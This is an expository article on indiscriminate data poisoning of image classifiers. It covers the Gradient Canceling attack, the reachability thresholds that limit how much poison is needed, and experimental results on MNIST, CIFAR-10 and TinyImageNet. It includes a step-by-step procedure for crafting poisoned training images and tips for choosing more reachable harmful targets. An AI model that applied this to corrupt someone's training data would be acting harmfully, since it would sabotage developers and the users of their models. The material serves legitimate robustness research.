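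Against SVMs, the KKT attack lowered overall accuracy about as much as the new attack with the same number of poisoned examples, but it failed against logistic regression. With 3,907 poisoned images of 1s and 7s and a target accuracy of 84.5%, the KKT attack left the logistic regression model at 97.1% accuracy, while the new attack lowered it to 87.1%.

The drawback is that the attack trains a model in every round. The attack in the last row of the table took more than 6,000 training runs, which is tolerable for an SVM. Poisoning the MNIST convolutional network with 1,260 images would require training the network 1,260 times. Adding two copies of each example per round roughly halved the time with little loss in success rate, but the number of runs still grows with the amount of poison. The convergence proof also does not cover neural networks.

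### Stronger targets from parameter corruption

Both of these attacks take their targets from flipped labels. Lu and colleagues considered such targets too weak and took theirs from gradient-based parameter corruption (GradPC), the direct edit they had compared with TGDA. GradPC moves the parameters along the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that GradPC did more damage than random edits of the same length on all their tasks.

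Two of the main papers on these attacks describe the limit on the edit, ε_w, differently. For Lu and colleagues it limits the relative change in the parameters. If *w*<sub>C</sub> is the clean model and lengths are Euclidean, this means

$$\frac{\|q-w_C\|}{\|w_C\|}\le\varepsilon_w$$

The 2024 paper on pre-trained feature extractors instead describes a squared distance. For a parameter vector with norm 10, a relative change of 0.5 is a distance of 5 and a squared distance of 25. Here, ε_w always means the relative change.

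The attacker can make GradPC's target parameters more harmful by raising the limit ε_w, but GradPC isn't guaranteed to find the most harmful parameters within that limit. On MNIST, with ε_w = 0.1, it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.44 points, while a random edit of the same nominal size lowered it by 27.13. At ε_w = 1, GradPC was again more harmful, lowering accuracy by 86.15 points, compared with 79.87 for the random edit. Lu and colleagues do not explain the random edit's larger effect at ε_w = 0.1, which goes against the earlier finding.

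Training on the clean data and the flipped examples produces the flipped-label target, so at least one poison set is known to lead to it. No training set produced the GradPC target, and possibly none can.

### Gradient Canceling step by step

Gradient Canceling (GC) is the attack that Lu and colleagues developed from the KKT attack for use on neural networks. It takes any target *q* and looks for poisoned images that minimize half the squared length of the residual *r*:

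$$\min_P\;\tfrac12\|r\|^2,\qquad r=g(C)+\varepsilon_d\,g(P)$$

The residual is zero exactly when the poison cancels the clean gradient. The algorithm has two preparatory steps and a loop.

1. **Initialise.** The attacker draws a random sample of ε_d|*C*| clean images as the first version of the poison set. In the experiments, the labels stay as they are and only the pixels change.
2. **Compute the clean gradient.** The attacker evaluates *g(C)* at the target parameters. This vector never changes again.
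3. **Compute the residual.** In each round the attacker evaluates the average gradient of the current poisoned images at *q*, multiplies it by ε_d and adds *g(C)*.
4. **Differentiate.** For the pixels *x*<sub>j</sub> of each poisoned image *z*<sub>j</sub>, the attacker computes

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\,\tfrac12\|r\|^2=\frac{1}{|C|}\,\nabla_x\nabla_w\ell(z_j;q)\;r$$

5. **Step.** Each image moves a small distance against this derivative, which shortens the residual.
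6. **Project.** If an image has left the admissible set, the attacker replaces it with the nearest admissible one. When the only rule is that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, this means clipping them to that range.

The derivative in step 4 contains the same cross derivative as the formula for implicit differentiation, but not the inverse Hessian. The program also doesn't need to store the cross derivative as a matrix, because it can take the inner product of *r*, held constant, with the image's parameter gradient and differentiate the resulting number with respect to the pixels. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

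Lu and colleagues ran the loop for 1,000 epochs without training the simulated model. The projection in step 6 restricts the attack considerably, and their main results come from poison made without it.

The target parameters can come from any source, including another poisoning attack. In one test, TGDA used as many poisoned images as clean ones and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 4.76 points. GC then used the resulting parameters as its target and lowered accuracy by 4.68 points with the same number of poisoned images.

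### Changing the mixture or moving the images

Whether the cancelling problem is convex depends on what the attacker varies. Suppose the attacker chooses a distribution over all possible examples, which sets the weight of each one. The average gradient is linear in those weights, so the squared residual is a convex function of the distribution. If the set of allowed distributions is also convex, every local minimum is a global one.

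This argument does not hold for GC, which moves a fixed number of equally weighted images around in pixel space. If one poisoned image is a distorted 3 and another a distorted 8, the gradient of a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two is generally not the average of their gradients. The squared residual can then have local minima where the images get stuck, so when GC stops at a nonzero residual, a different starting point or step size might still reach the target.

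The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Lu and colleagues describe as an alternative, keeps the convex form. In each round it searches for the single example whose gradient points most strongly against the current residual:

$$z_t\in\arg\min_z\;\big\langle r_t,\;\nabla_w\ell(z;q)\big\rangle$$

It then shifts some weight to that example, for instance a share of 2/(*t* + 2) in round *t*, and scales down the other weights. If it starts from one example, the distribution contains at most *t* + 1 examples after *t* rounds. Like the attack of Suya and colleagues, this method builds the poison one example at a time, but it computes every gradient at the fixed target, so it doesn't need retraining.

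The hard part becomes finding *z*<sub>t</sub>, which is itself a non-convex problem for a neural network. The method also produces weighted examples, but an attacker can usually upload only whole images and would have to sample them from the weighted distribution. Lu and colleagues chose to modify the images directly for this reason.

GC and gradient matching both compare gradients at fixed parameters. Gradient matching aligns only the directions of the gradients, so it doesn't determine where training ends. In GC the length matters as much as the direction, because the gradients have to cancel at one chosen point. Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on a small linear regression problem with different poisoning fractions. GC led to the same target parameters every time, while gradient matching led to different parameters for each fraction.

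### Trading harm against reachability

The ideal target parameters have a high test error and a low loss on the clean training data. In an indiscriminate attack these goals conflict, because the test and training data come from the same source. Parameters that misclassify many test images will usually misclassify many training images too, so the poison has to cancel a larger clean gradient.

The conflict is only partial, because accuracy counts only mistakes while the loss also depends on confidence. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the model less confident. A harmful model makes many confident mistakes, and these add less to the loss when its confidence falls. Lu and colleagues halved the weights of their target for logistic regression on MNIST, and the accuracy drop from 3% poison rose from 22.97 to 44.11 percentage points.

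The recommended procedure for choosing a target starts with GradPC, which the attacker uses to prepare candidates with different values of ε_w. A simple formula gives a threshold for each candidate, a poisoning fraction below which no poison can produce it. The attacker discards candidates whose threshold exceeds the poisoning budget and runs GC on the rest, using a budget near each candidate's threshold. The attacker keeps the candidates for which GC reduces the squared residual to less than a tenth of its initial value, then picks the one that does the most damage on validation images.

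The experiments suggest that this procedure may be too cautious. In the main tests, the targets on MNIST had thresholds between about 1 and 2.5, so reaching them would take at least roughly one poisoned image for every clean one. GC still did substantial damage with 3% poisoning when it aimed at them. Koh and colleagues had likewise found that, with SVMs, aiming at an ambitious decoy and falling short sometimes raised the test error more than reaching a modest one exactly. An attacker who only wants a less accurate model doesn't need to reach *q*, because aiming at an unreachable target may still push training in a harmful direction.

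### When a zero gradient is not enough

For a strictly convex loss, cancelling the gradient settles the matter. Such a loss has at most one stationary point, which is its minimum, so a developer who trains to convergence must end at *q*. Near misses are also harmless if the training loss is strongly convex. When its curvature is at least *m* in every direction, the trained parameters *w*<sub>∗</sub> satisfy

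$$\|w_*-q\|\le\frac{\|r\|}{(1+\varepsilon_d)\,m}$$

A small residual then guarantees that training ends close to the target.

Neither conclusion carries over to a neural network. If the gradient is zero at *q*, *q* may be a saddle point or a maximum of the mixed loss, and the random noise in ordinary training would soon push the parameters away from it. Lu and colleagues mention that the definition of a reachable target could include requirements on curvature or stability, but GC does not impose any. A small residual also means little in a nearly flat direction, where the closest minimum may be far from *q*.

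Even if *q* is a stable minimum of the mixed loss, there will be many other minima. The developer's training run may settle in one that fits both the clean and the poisoned images well. A large accuracy drop after retraining does not prove that the network ended up near *q*.

If no admissible poison makes the gradient at *q* zero, training to convergence cannot end at *q*, because *q* is not a stationary point of the loss on any mix of clean and poisoned data. This holds for both SVMs and deep networks.

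## How much poison does a given target require?

To cancel the clean gradient at a target *q*, the poison must have an average gradient of exactly −*g(C)*/ε_d. Whether the attacker can supply it depends on which gradients the admissible examples have at *q*, and Lu and colleagues built a definition on this. A target is poisoning reachable at a poisoned share λ if some admissible poison distribution *P* satisfies

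$$(1-\lambda)\,g(C)+\lambda\,g(P)=0$$

This is the earlier cancelling condition divided by 1 + ε_d. Because *P* is a distribution, the attacker may give each poisoned example any weight. A real poison set, in which every example counts equally, is a special case, so if no distribution can reach a target, no real poison set can either. The definition does not account for how hard the poison is to find.

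### The gradients that poison can supply

Let *G* be the set of average gradients *g(P)* at *q* for all admissible distributions. Mixing two distributions mixes their average gradients in the same proportions. If the admissible distributions form a convex set, *G* is therefore convex too: it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The criterion of Lu and colleagues then amounts to

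$$q\ \text{is reachable}\iff -\frac{g(C)}{\varepsilon_d}\in G$$

The required gradient lies on a ray that starts at the origin and points in the opposite direction to *g(C)*. The gradient is near the origin when there is plenty of poison, and it moves outwards along the ray as the poisoning fraction shrinks. Any amount of poison is enough if *G* contains the whole ray, but if the ray leaves *G* at some point, the attack needs a minimum poisoning fraction.

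Extra poison never makes a target harder to reach, provided that clean examples are admissible as poison. Once the gradients cancel, an attacker with budget to spare can add copies of the whole mixed dataset, whose average gradient at *q* is zero. If *G* does not contain the origin, no amount of poison can make *q* a stationary point, even if the attacker replaces all the training data, as with unlearnable examples.

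### Least squares has no threshold

Consider a linear model that predicts a number *y* from an input vector *x* as ⟨*q*, *x*⟩, with half the squared error as its loss. The gradient on one example is

$$\big(\langle q,x\rangle-y\big)\,x$$

An attacker who can choose any input and any label can produce any gradient *v* with a single example. The attacker sets the input to *x* = −*v* and the label to one more than the model's prediction, so the bracket is −1 and the gradient is *v*. *G* is therefore the entire space, and every target is reachable at every positive poisoning fraction. A penalty on large weights does not change this, since it only adds a fixed vector to the gradient at a fixed target.

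Smaller amounts of poison require more extreme inputs. To cancel the clean gradient, the attacker needs *x* = *g(C)*/ε_d. If the poison fraction ε_d is one in a thousand, *x* must be 1,000 times as long as the clean gradient. When Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling (GC) on a small synthetic regression problem, the poisoned points moved further from the clean data as the fraction fell.

Limiting the inputs sets a minimum ratio of poisoned to clean data that the attacker needs. In the earlier example, 99 clean numbers had a mean of 0, the target was 1, and a single poisoned number of 100 was enough. Suppose the developer discards every number above 10. The gradient at the target is 1 − *x*, so each poisoned number now contributes −9 at best, and the attacker needs at least 1/9 as many poisoned numbers as clean ones, which is eleven numbers, all equal to 10.

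### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression behaves differently even with unlimited inputs. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and multiply each input by its label to get *x̃* = *yx*. The margin *t* = ⟨*q*, *x̃*⟩ is positive when the target classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the target's confidence. The loss and its gradient are

$$\ell=\log\!\big(1+e^{-t}\big),\qquad \nabla_w\ell=-\frac{\tilde x}{1+e^{t}}$$

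The factor 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*t*</sup>) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the poison cancels the clean gradient, the inner products of both gradients with *q* must cancel as well:

$$\langle q,g(C)\rangle=\varepsilon_d\cdot\operatorname*{average}_{P}\left[\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}\right]$$

The attacker cannot change the left-hand side. It measures how fast the clean loss rises when all the weights in *q* grow in proportion, which makes the model more confident without changing its predictions. For a target that makes many confident mistakes, it is positive, because training on the clean data alone would make the model less confident. The poison has to push training towards higher confidence by the same amount.

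Each poisoned example's pull is its margin multiplied by the model's error on it, and the error shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 0 the pull is zero. It reaches 0.269 at a margin of 1, but at a margin of 10 it is below 0.0005, because the model already fits the example almost perfectly. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(t-1)\,e^{t}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t\approx1.2785,\qquad \max_t\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}=t-1\approx0.2785$$

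At this best margin, the target gives the poisoned example's label a probability of 78%. No example can pull harder, however extreme its input, so the attacker needs

$$\varepsilon_d\ \ge\ \tau(q)=\max\left\{\frac{\langle q,g(C)\rangle}{0.2785},\,0\right\}$$

Below τ, the cancelling condition has no solution. Above it, Lu and colleagues construct one by placing all the poison at *x̃* = α*g(C)* for some number α. Every poisoned gradient then lies on the same line as the clean gradient, so the attacker only has to make the lengths match:

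$$\frac{\varepsilon_d\,\alpha}{1+\exp\!\big(\alpha\langle q,g(C)\rangle\big)}=1$$

If ⟨*q*, *g(C)*⟩ is positive, this equation has a solution exactly when ε_d ≥ τ. If the inner product is zero or negative, the equation has a solution for every positive ε_d. The threshold is therefore exact when the attacker can choose every coordinate of *x̃* freely. The poison in this construction is copies of a single example, and each copy counts towards the budget.

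Computing τ takes one pass over the clean data and no training. Suya and colleagues derive a lower bound by comparing the target's loss with that of other parameters. When the comparison is with a slightly shrunken copy of *q*, their bound approaches the same formula as the shrinkage goes to zero.

The constant 0.2785 appeared earlier in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015), where Liu and Zhu worked out how many examples a teacher needs to make a learner arrive at chosen parameters when there is no other training data. Their logistic regression has a penalty of (ρ/2)‖*q*‖², where ρ sets its strength. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and the teacher must cancel that pull much as an attacker must cancel the clean gradient. For a model without a bias term, the minimum is ρ‖*q*‖²/0.2785 examples, rounded up.

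The largest pull is 1 for the hinge loss of a support vector machine (SVM) and about 0.368 for the exponential loss, both at a margin of 1. These values alone don't determine which model is more resistant, because the clean gradient in the numerator also depends on the loss.

Lu and colleagues also describe a loss for which the constant is zero. It is a smoothed version of the loss used by the perceptron, an early linear classifier. It has no gradient on correctly classified examples, so poisoned data can never push the model towards more confidence. A target that separates the clean classes perfectly is therefore already a stationary point, but one that misclassifies any clean example can't be reached while any clean data remains. They add that this loss may not be sensible in practice.

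### Three training points

Lu and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three training points on a line, two positive ones at 1 and −1 and a negative one at 0. The model has a slope and a bias, and it labels a point at position *x* positive if slope × *x* + bias is greater than zero. Because the positive points are symmetric around the negative one, training on the clean data produces a slope of 0. The model's output then doesn't depend on position, and its bias is the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative examples, ln 2.

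Let the target have slope 0 and bias 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. It gives every point an 80% probability of being positive. The model's error is 0.2 on each positive point and 0.8 on the negative one, so the gradient for the bias, summed over the three points, is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The average is 0.133, the gradient for the slope is zero, and

$$\tau=\frac{(2\ln2)\times0.1333}{0.2785}\approx0.664$$

Lu and colleagues round this to 0.67. For three clean points, the unrounded value gives 1.99 poisoned points, so one added point cannot produce the target. Two can, if both are positive and lie at 0. Each contributes −0.2 to the gradient for the bias, which cancels the clean total of 0.4, and neither contributes to the gradient for the slope. The data then contain four positive points and one negative, so the log-odds of a positive label are ln 4, which is the target bias.

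The two added points make up a fraction of 0.667. This is slightly more than τ because the formula assumes poison at the best margin, 1.2785. With a slope of 0, every positive point has a margin of 1.386 wherever it lies, so its pull is 0.2773 instead of 0.2785.

The table gives thresholds for several biases with the slope fixed at 0. The last column follows from the ratio of positive to negative examples, with fractional weights allowed.

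| Target bias | Probability of a positive label | τ | Fraction needed with real points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ln 2 | 80% | 0.664 | 0.667 |
| 1.5 ln 2 | 74% | 0.269 | 0.276 |
| ln 2 (clean solution) | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 ln 2 | 59% | 0 | 0.138 |

The last row exposes a gap in the theory of Lu and colleagues, who write that any positive amount of poison can produce this target. They treat the bias as one more weight by attaching a constant 1 to every input, but their construction replaces that 1 with a number that grows like 1/ε_d. A real poisoned point always keeps the 1, so it can lower the bias only by adding to the negative class, and a bias of 0.5 ln 2 requires 1.41 negatives for every 2 positives. In a model with a bias, τ is still a valid lower bound, but that much poison may not be enough.

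### Shrinking the target

All four targets in the table make the same predictions, because each has a slope of 0 and a positive bias. They differ only in confidence. Two are more confident than the clean solution, and the more confident of these has the higher threshold.

This holds for logistic regression in general. Multiplying both the slope and the bias by the same positive number *s* leaves every predicted label unchanged. The numerator of τ becomes *s* times the rate at which the clean loss rises along the line from the origin through *q*. Since the loss is convex, this rate cannot increase as *s* gets smaller. Shrinking a target therefore never raises its threshold, and the threshold approaches zero as *s* does.

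Lu and colleagues computed that halving the target on MNIST lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54 for logistic regression and from 0.98 to 0.42 for the convolutional network. They also tested the effect of shrinking the target on the three points. With a poisoning fraction of 0.52, GC could not cancel the gradient at the target with bias 2 ln 2, whatever the learning rate. After they divided the target by 1.1, which lowered its threshold to about 0.51, GC succeeded at once.

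Liu and Zhu's results also show that producing exact parameters can take more examples than producing only their predictions. With a penalty strength of 1, teaching a weight vector of length 2 takes 15 examples. Teaching a vector of length 0.5 in the same direction, which has the same decision boundary, takes one.

### More than two classes

For a model with *c* classes, write *h*<sub>k</sub> for the scores, *p*<sub>k</sub> for the probabilities and *Q* for the target's matrix of weights. For an example of class *y*, the inner product of *Q* with the gradient is

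$$\sum_k p_k h_k-h_y$$

This is the average score, weighted by the model's own probabilities, minus the score of the correct class. An example's pull towards more confidence is the negative of this number, the correct class's lead over the average. Lu and colleagues prove that the pull is largest when all the wrong classes have equal scores. If the correct class leads each of them by *m*, the pull is

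$$\frac{(c-1)\,m}{e^{m}+c-1}\ \le\ W\!\left(\frac{c-1}{e}\right)$$

*W* is Lambert's function, defined by *W(z)e*<sup>*W(z)*</sup> = *z*. The maximum occurs at *m* = 1 + *W*((*c* − 1)/*e*), and the threshold becomes

$$\tau(c)=\max\left\{\frac{\langle Q,g(C)\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\,0\right\}$$

| Classes | Largest pull | Lead of the correct class | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2785 | 1.28 | 78% |
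| 10 | 1.101 | 2.10 | 48% |
| 200 | 3.147 | 4.15 | 24% |

With more classes, the correct class can score much higher than each of the others and still receive a low probability, because there are so many others. A single poisoned example can therefore have more influence on training, which weakens the lower bound on the amount of poison required.

The thresholds of about 1 to 2.5 given earlier for the MNIST targets are values of τ(2), which Lu and colleagues reported because they found it a better guide in practice than the more conservative τ(*c*). For ten classes the proof supports only τ(10), which is about a quarter as large and puts the minimum for those targets between about 0.25 and 0.63 poisoned images per clean image. That is still far above 3%. For their target on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, τ(2) is 1.08 but τ(200) is just under 0.10, so the proof doesn't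 rule out reaching the target with 10% poison.

A poisoning fraction above τ(*c*) doesn't guarantee success. With ten classes, the full condition is a ten-by-ten table of equations, each pairing one class's score with the model's error on a class. The threshold uses only the sum along the diagonal. Poison may match that sum without satisfying each equation, for example by pulling too hard on one digit and too weakly on another. With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters, and the single condition is enough.

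The number of distinct poisoned examples also matters. Each example contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient of the head, so cancelling the clean gradient requires at least as many distinct examples as the rank of that gradient, which can be as high as nine for ten classes. Copies of a single image, which are enough for two-class logistic regression, cannot cancel a gradient whose rank is greater than one.

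### Neural networks

In a neural network, the linear head receives a feature vector instead of the raw input. The inner product of the head's weights with their gradient still depends only on the scores, so the bound τ(*c*) applies unchanged. It holds for any feature extractor and any poisoned image, because every image produces scores.

The threshold does not account for the other equations for the head, the need for admissible images or the gradients of a trained extractor, so a low threshold is weak evidence that a network can be driven to the target. Lu and colleagues note that other combinations of the head's equations also give necessary conditions, and that a well-chosen combination might tighten the bound.

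Shrinking the last layer also works here, but it removes only one obstacle, because the extractor's gradients at the new target may still be just as hard to cancel.

### Unreachable parameters and impossible damage

Poison below the threshold τ(*q*) cannot make *q* a stationary point, but it may still lower accuracy as much as *q* would, because other equally harmful parameters may have lower thresholds. Ruling out that damage requires showing that every sufficiently harmful parameter vector is unreachable. Lu and colleagues frame the problem this way, using a set of harmful targets instead of a single one, and credit a reviewer with the warning that checking an ambitious set may not be computationally feasible.

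The scaling argument shows that no such proof exists for logistic regression with unlimited inputs. An attacker can scale down any harmful target until its threshold falls below the attacker's budget, and the smaller copy makes the same mistakes. This is true even of the worst target, the clean model with the sign of every weight reversed.

Suppose the model has no bias, there are 1,000 clean examples with an average margin of 3, and the attacker adds one poisoned example. The attacker has to shrink the reversed model by a factor of about 5,400. The poisoned input then needs a margin of nearly 7,000 on the reversed model's original scale, about 2,300 times the average clean margin. If the developer accepts such an input and trains to convergence, the model will misclassify everything it used to classify correctly.

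The standard measure of this kind of fragility in robust statistics is an estimator's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that someone must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. Corrupting one observation is enough for an average or a least-squares fit, while a median requires corrupting about half the data. Reachability is a stronger property than this, since it means that a tiny amount of poison can move a least-squares model to any chosen parameters, not just far away.

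The usual breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make a model's estimates grow without bound, can be misleading for classifiers. *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression* (Dong and Guo, 2020) proves that the estimates in this model always stay bounded, so by the usual measure it never breaks down. The paper also gives an upper bound on the fraction of corrupted data needed for the opposite failure, in which the slope shrinks to zero.

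In *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018) argue that robustness should be measured by the direction of the weight vector rather than its length, since only the direction (together with the bias) determines the predictions. They count a classifier as broken when its weight vector is at least 90 degrees from the correct one. By this measure, a single corrupted example is enough to break any linear classifier whose loss decreases with the margin and has no upper limit, including logistic regression and SVMs.

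The proof places one example on the wrong side of the boundary and extremely far from it. Any weight vector that misclassifies this example has an enormous loss, so training must produce one that fits it. If the example lies directly opposite the correct weight vector, every weight vector that fits it is at least 90 degrees from the correct one.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of a single poisoned point on a dataset of 200 points in two dimensions, split evenly between classes centred at 1 and −1 on the horizontal axis. They replaced one positive point with an outlier near −240. The error rates of logistic regression and AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss, rose to 45%, and that of the SVM rose to 44.5%, which is close to guessing. All the weight vectors remained bounded.

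The unbounded loss causes this, as *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) also argues for the SVM's hinge loss. If the loss on one example cannot exceed a fixed value, training can leave an outlier unfitted. For bounded losses, Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of corrupted examples needed grows in proportion to the size of the training set, provided that the clean data favours the correct direction by a fixed amount. Their proof covers only the global minimum, which training may not reach because a bounded loss is not convex.

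### Limits on the inputs

Data filters, limits on pixel values and other restrictions on the poison make *G* smaller. The threshold τ is still a lower bound, since these restrictions can only raise the true minimum. *On the Limits of Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) includes the size of the permitted set among the factors that correlate closely with how well existing attacks perform.

Restricting only the labels may have no effect. In logistic regression without a bias, the loss depends only on the product of input and label, so an attacker who cannot change a label can negate the input instead. This is not possible if the inputs are limited to pixel values between 0 and 1.

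If no admissible example has a gradient longer than *B* at the target, then the poison's average gradient cannot be longer either, and the attacker needs

$$\varepsilon_d\ \ge\ \frac{\|g(C)\|}{B}$$

In two-class logistic regression the error is at most 1, so *B* is at most the length of the longest admissible input. This bound applies in every direction, whereas τ uses only the direction of *q*. The bound also gives least squares a positive threshold, as in the example where the poisoned numbers could not exceed 10.

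Bounded inputs also limit what the attacker gains by shrinking the target. When *s* is very small, the model is unsure about everything and its error on each example is close to one half. Poison then balances the clean data only if its margins make up for the clean ones. If *M* is the largest margin that any admissible input has under *q*, then however far the attacker shrinks the target,

$$\varepsilon_d\ \ge\ \frac{-\,\text{average clean margin under } q}{M}$$

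Under the reversed model, the clean examples have an average margin of −3. If a filter keeps every input's margin at or below 12, reaching any shrunken version of this target requires a poisoning fraction of at least 25%, whereas one example in a thousand was enough without the filter.

Even this doesn't rule out a large loss of accuracy, because accuracy depends on the number of mistakes, while the bound uses the average margin. Suppose another target gives 60 clean examples a margin of −1 and 40 a margin of +10. It is wrong 60% of the time, but its average margin is +3.4, so the bound does not rule it out. A guarantee on accuracy has to cover the harmful target that requires the least poison, and the thresholds for a few targets chosen by parameter corruption are not enough to identify it.

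## How close do poisoned inputs come to a direct parameter edit?

Lu and colleagues (2023) ran Gradient Canceling (GC) against five image classifiers, using target parameters from gradient-based parameter corruption (GradPC), which edits parameters directly. The experiments measure how much of the direct edit's damage an attacker can do through training data alone, and test whether the threshold τ predicts how much poison the attack needs.

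### Models and targets

Three of the models classify MNIST digits: logistic regression, a three-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network (CNN). The other two are ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and the deeper ResNet-34, trained on TinyImageNet. Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images for validation, which left 42,000 and 35,000 clean images. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images and a separate validation set. At a poisoning fraction of 3%, the attacker adds 1,260 images to MNIST, 1,050 to CIFAR-10 and 3,000 to TinyImageNet.

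The size of each edit was chosen using the validation images, so GradPC never used the test set. The target parameters for the two MNIST networks lower accuracy as much as the edits with ε_w = 0.5. Logistic regression used ε_w = 1 to get a larger accuracy drop and a threshold worth testing.

Each accuracy drop comes from retraining from scratch with a shared random seed. Lu and colleagues report one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

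### Damage at each amount of poison

The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. In the last column, the poisoning fraction equals τ(2), the two-class version of the threshold.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Direct edit | GC, 3% | GC, 10% | GC, 100% | GC at τ(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
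| CNN | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

With 3% poison, GC did 30% to 63% as much damage as the direct edit. The accuracy drop exceeded the poisoning fraction in every model. It was twice the fraction for the fully connected network and more than seven times the fraction for logistic regression. Lu describes a drop larger than the poisoning fraction as a goal that TGDA, the earlier gradient attack, had not met.

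For logistic regression, 3% poison did slightly more damage than the smaller direct edit (ε_w = 0.5), which lowered accuracy by 22.55 points. TGDA had lowered it by only 2.79 points with the same number of poisoned images, so much of the original gap between poisoning and direct edits arose because TGDA is a weak attack. For the CNN, the accuracy drop from poisoning rose from 1.11 to 9.55 points, still well short of the direct edit's 24.78.

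Coming close to the full edit's damage took far more poison. At τ(2), GC did 92% to 98% of that damage, but τ(2) is close to or above 1 for every model. For the fully connected network it is 2.48, or about 104,000 poisoned images to 42,000 clean ones. Poison makes up 71% of that training data, and few attackers could supply that much.

### Why Gradient Canceling beats the earlier attacks

Lu and colleagues compared GC with TGDA and gradient matching. To make gradient matching target overall accuracy instead of single predictions, they replaced the attacker's loss with a reversed loss on the clean data, −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. This loss is low when *p* is low.

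| Model | TGDA, 3% | TGDA, 10% | TGDA, 100% | Matching, 3% | Matching, 10% | Matching, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 | 3.33 | 8.14 | 12.13 |
| Fully connected network | 1.50 | 1.72 | 5.49 | 2.82 | 3.71 | 4.03 |
| CNN | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 | 2.01 | 3.80 | 6.94 |
| ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
| ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 | 5.53 | 7.72 | 10.85 |

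GC did more damage than both in every setting. Its lead is largest when there is little poison and can be small when there is a lot. For example, on ResNet-18 at the 100% poison level, GC lowered accuracy by 18.33 points and TGDA lowered it by 17.21.

The experiment in which GC targeted parameters produced by TGDA, using as many poisoned images as clean ones, helps explain the lead. The table gives its results for all three MNIST models and for smaller amounts of poison.

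| Target from TGDA | Target's accuracy drop | τ(2) | GC, 3% | GC, 10% | GC, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.97 | 2.33 | 2.66 | 3.39 | 5.53 |
| Fully connected network | 5.49 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 4.99 |
| CNN | 4.76 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 2.10 | 4.68 |

With these targets, GC did slightly less damage than TGDA at the same poisoning fraction in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the CNN at 10%, GC reached 2.10 points and TGDA 1.31. GC's advantage in the main results therefore seems to come mostly from GradPC's more harmful targets rather than from a better search for poison.

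Lu and colleagues also suggest using GC to check whether another attack uses more poison than it needs. The attacker trains a model on the other attack's poison, computes the threshold of the resulting parameters, and tries to reproduce them with fewer images. The CNN's threshold was 0.49, so half as many images might have been enough. However, GC recovered less than half of the damage at 10%, and they report no test between 10% and 100%.

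### Testing the threshold with two classes

For two-class logistic regression with no bias term and unlimited inputs, the theory gives the exact amount of poison that a target requires. The simplest test uses four points in the plane, labelled by the logical OR of their coordinates. Lu and colleagues copied each point 50 times with a little random noise, which gave 200 training examples that a clean model classifies perfectly. They then computed τ for a grid of target parameters, all of which misclassify every example.

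GC lowered accuracy from 100% to zero when the poisoning fraction was at least τ, but not when it was smaller. The average gradient at the target parameters, over clean and poisoned data, shrank as the fraction rose towards τ.

This result confirms each target's threshold but does not set a limit on the damage an attacker can do, because an attacker with too little poison to reach one target on the grid can aim at a shorter one in the same direction.

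Lu and colleagues ran similar tests on 1,000 synthetic examples with ten features and on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. Once the poison fraction passed τ, GC did about as much damage as GradPC. But as the number of features grew, GC tended to need a fraction higher than τ. They attribute this to the optimisation, which becomes harder with more features. The theory supports this explanation, at least for models without a bias term, because suitable poison exists above τ and an attack that falls short of the target has failed to find it.

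### Two thresholds for many classes

For more than two classes, the proof supports only the threshold τ(*c*), which is about a quarter of τ(2) for ten classes and an eleventh for 200. The table gives both thresholds and GC's damage as a percentage of the direct edit's.

| Model | τ(2) | τ(*c*) | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.29 | 32% | 90% | 95% |
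| Fully connected network | 2.48 | 0.63 | 30% | 49% | 60% |
| CNN | 0.98 | 0.25 | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 63% | 76% | 85% |
| ResNet-34 | 1.08 | 0.096 | 53% | 65% | 81% |

At 3% poison, all five targets are provably unreachable. At 10%, the four with ten classes are still provably unreachable, but ResNet-34 is just above its bound. At 100%, the proof doesn't rule out any of the five.

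GC did not reach its target even when the amount of poison exceeded τ(*c*). At 100% poison, the fully connected network received more than one and a half times this minimum, but its accuracy fell only 60% as much as it would have under the direct edit. For ResNet-34 at 10% poison, the drop was 65% as large as the edit's. Both results are consistent with the proof because τ(*c*) is only a lower bound on the poison needed.

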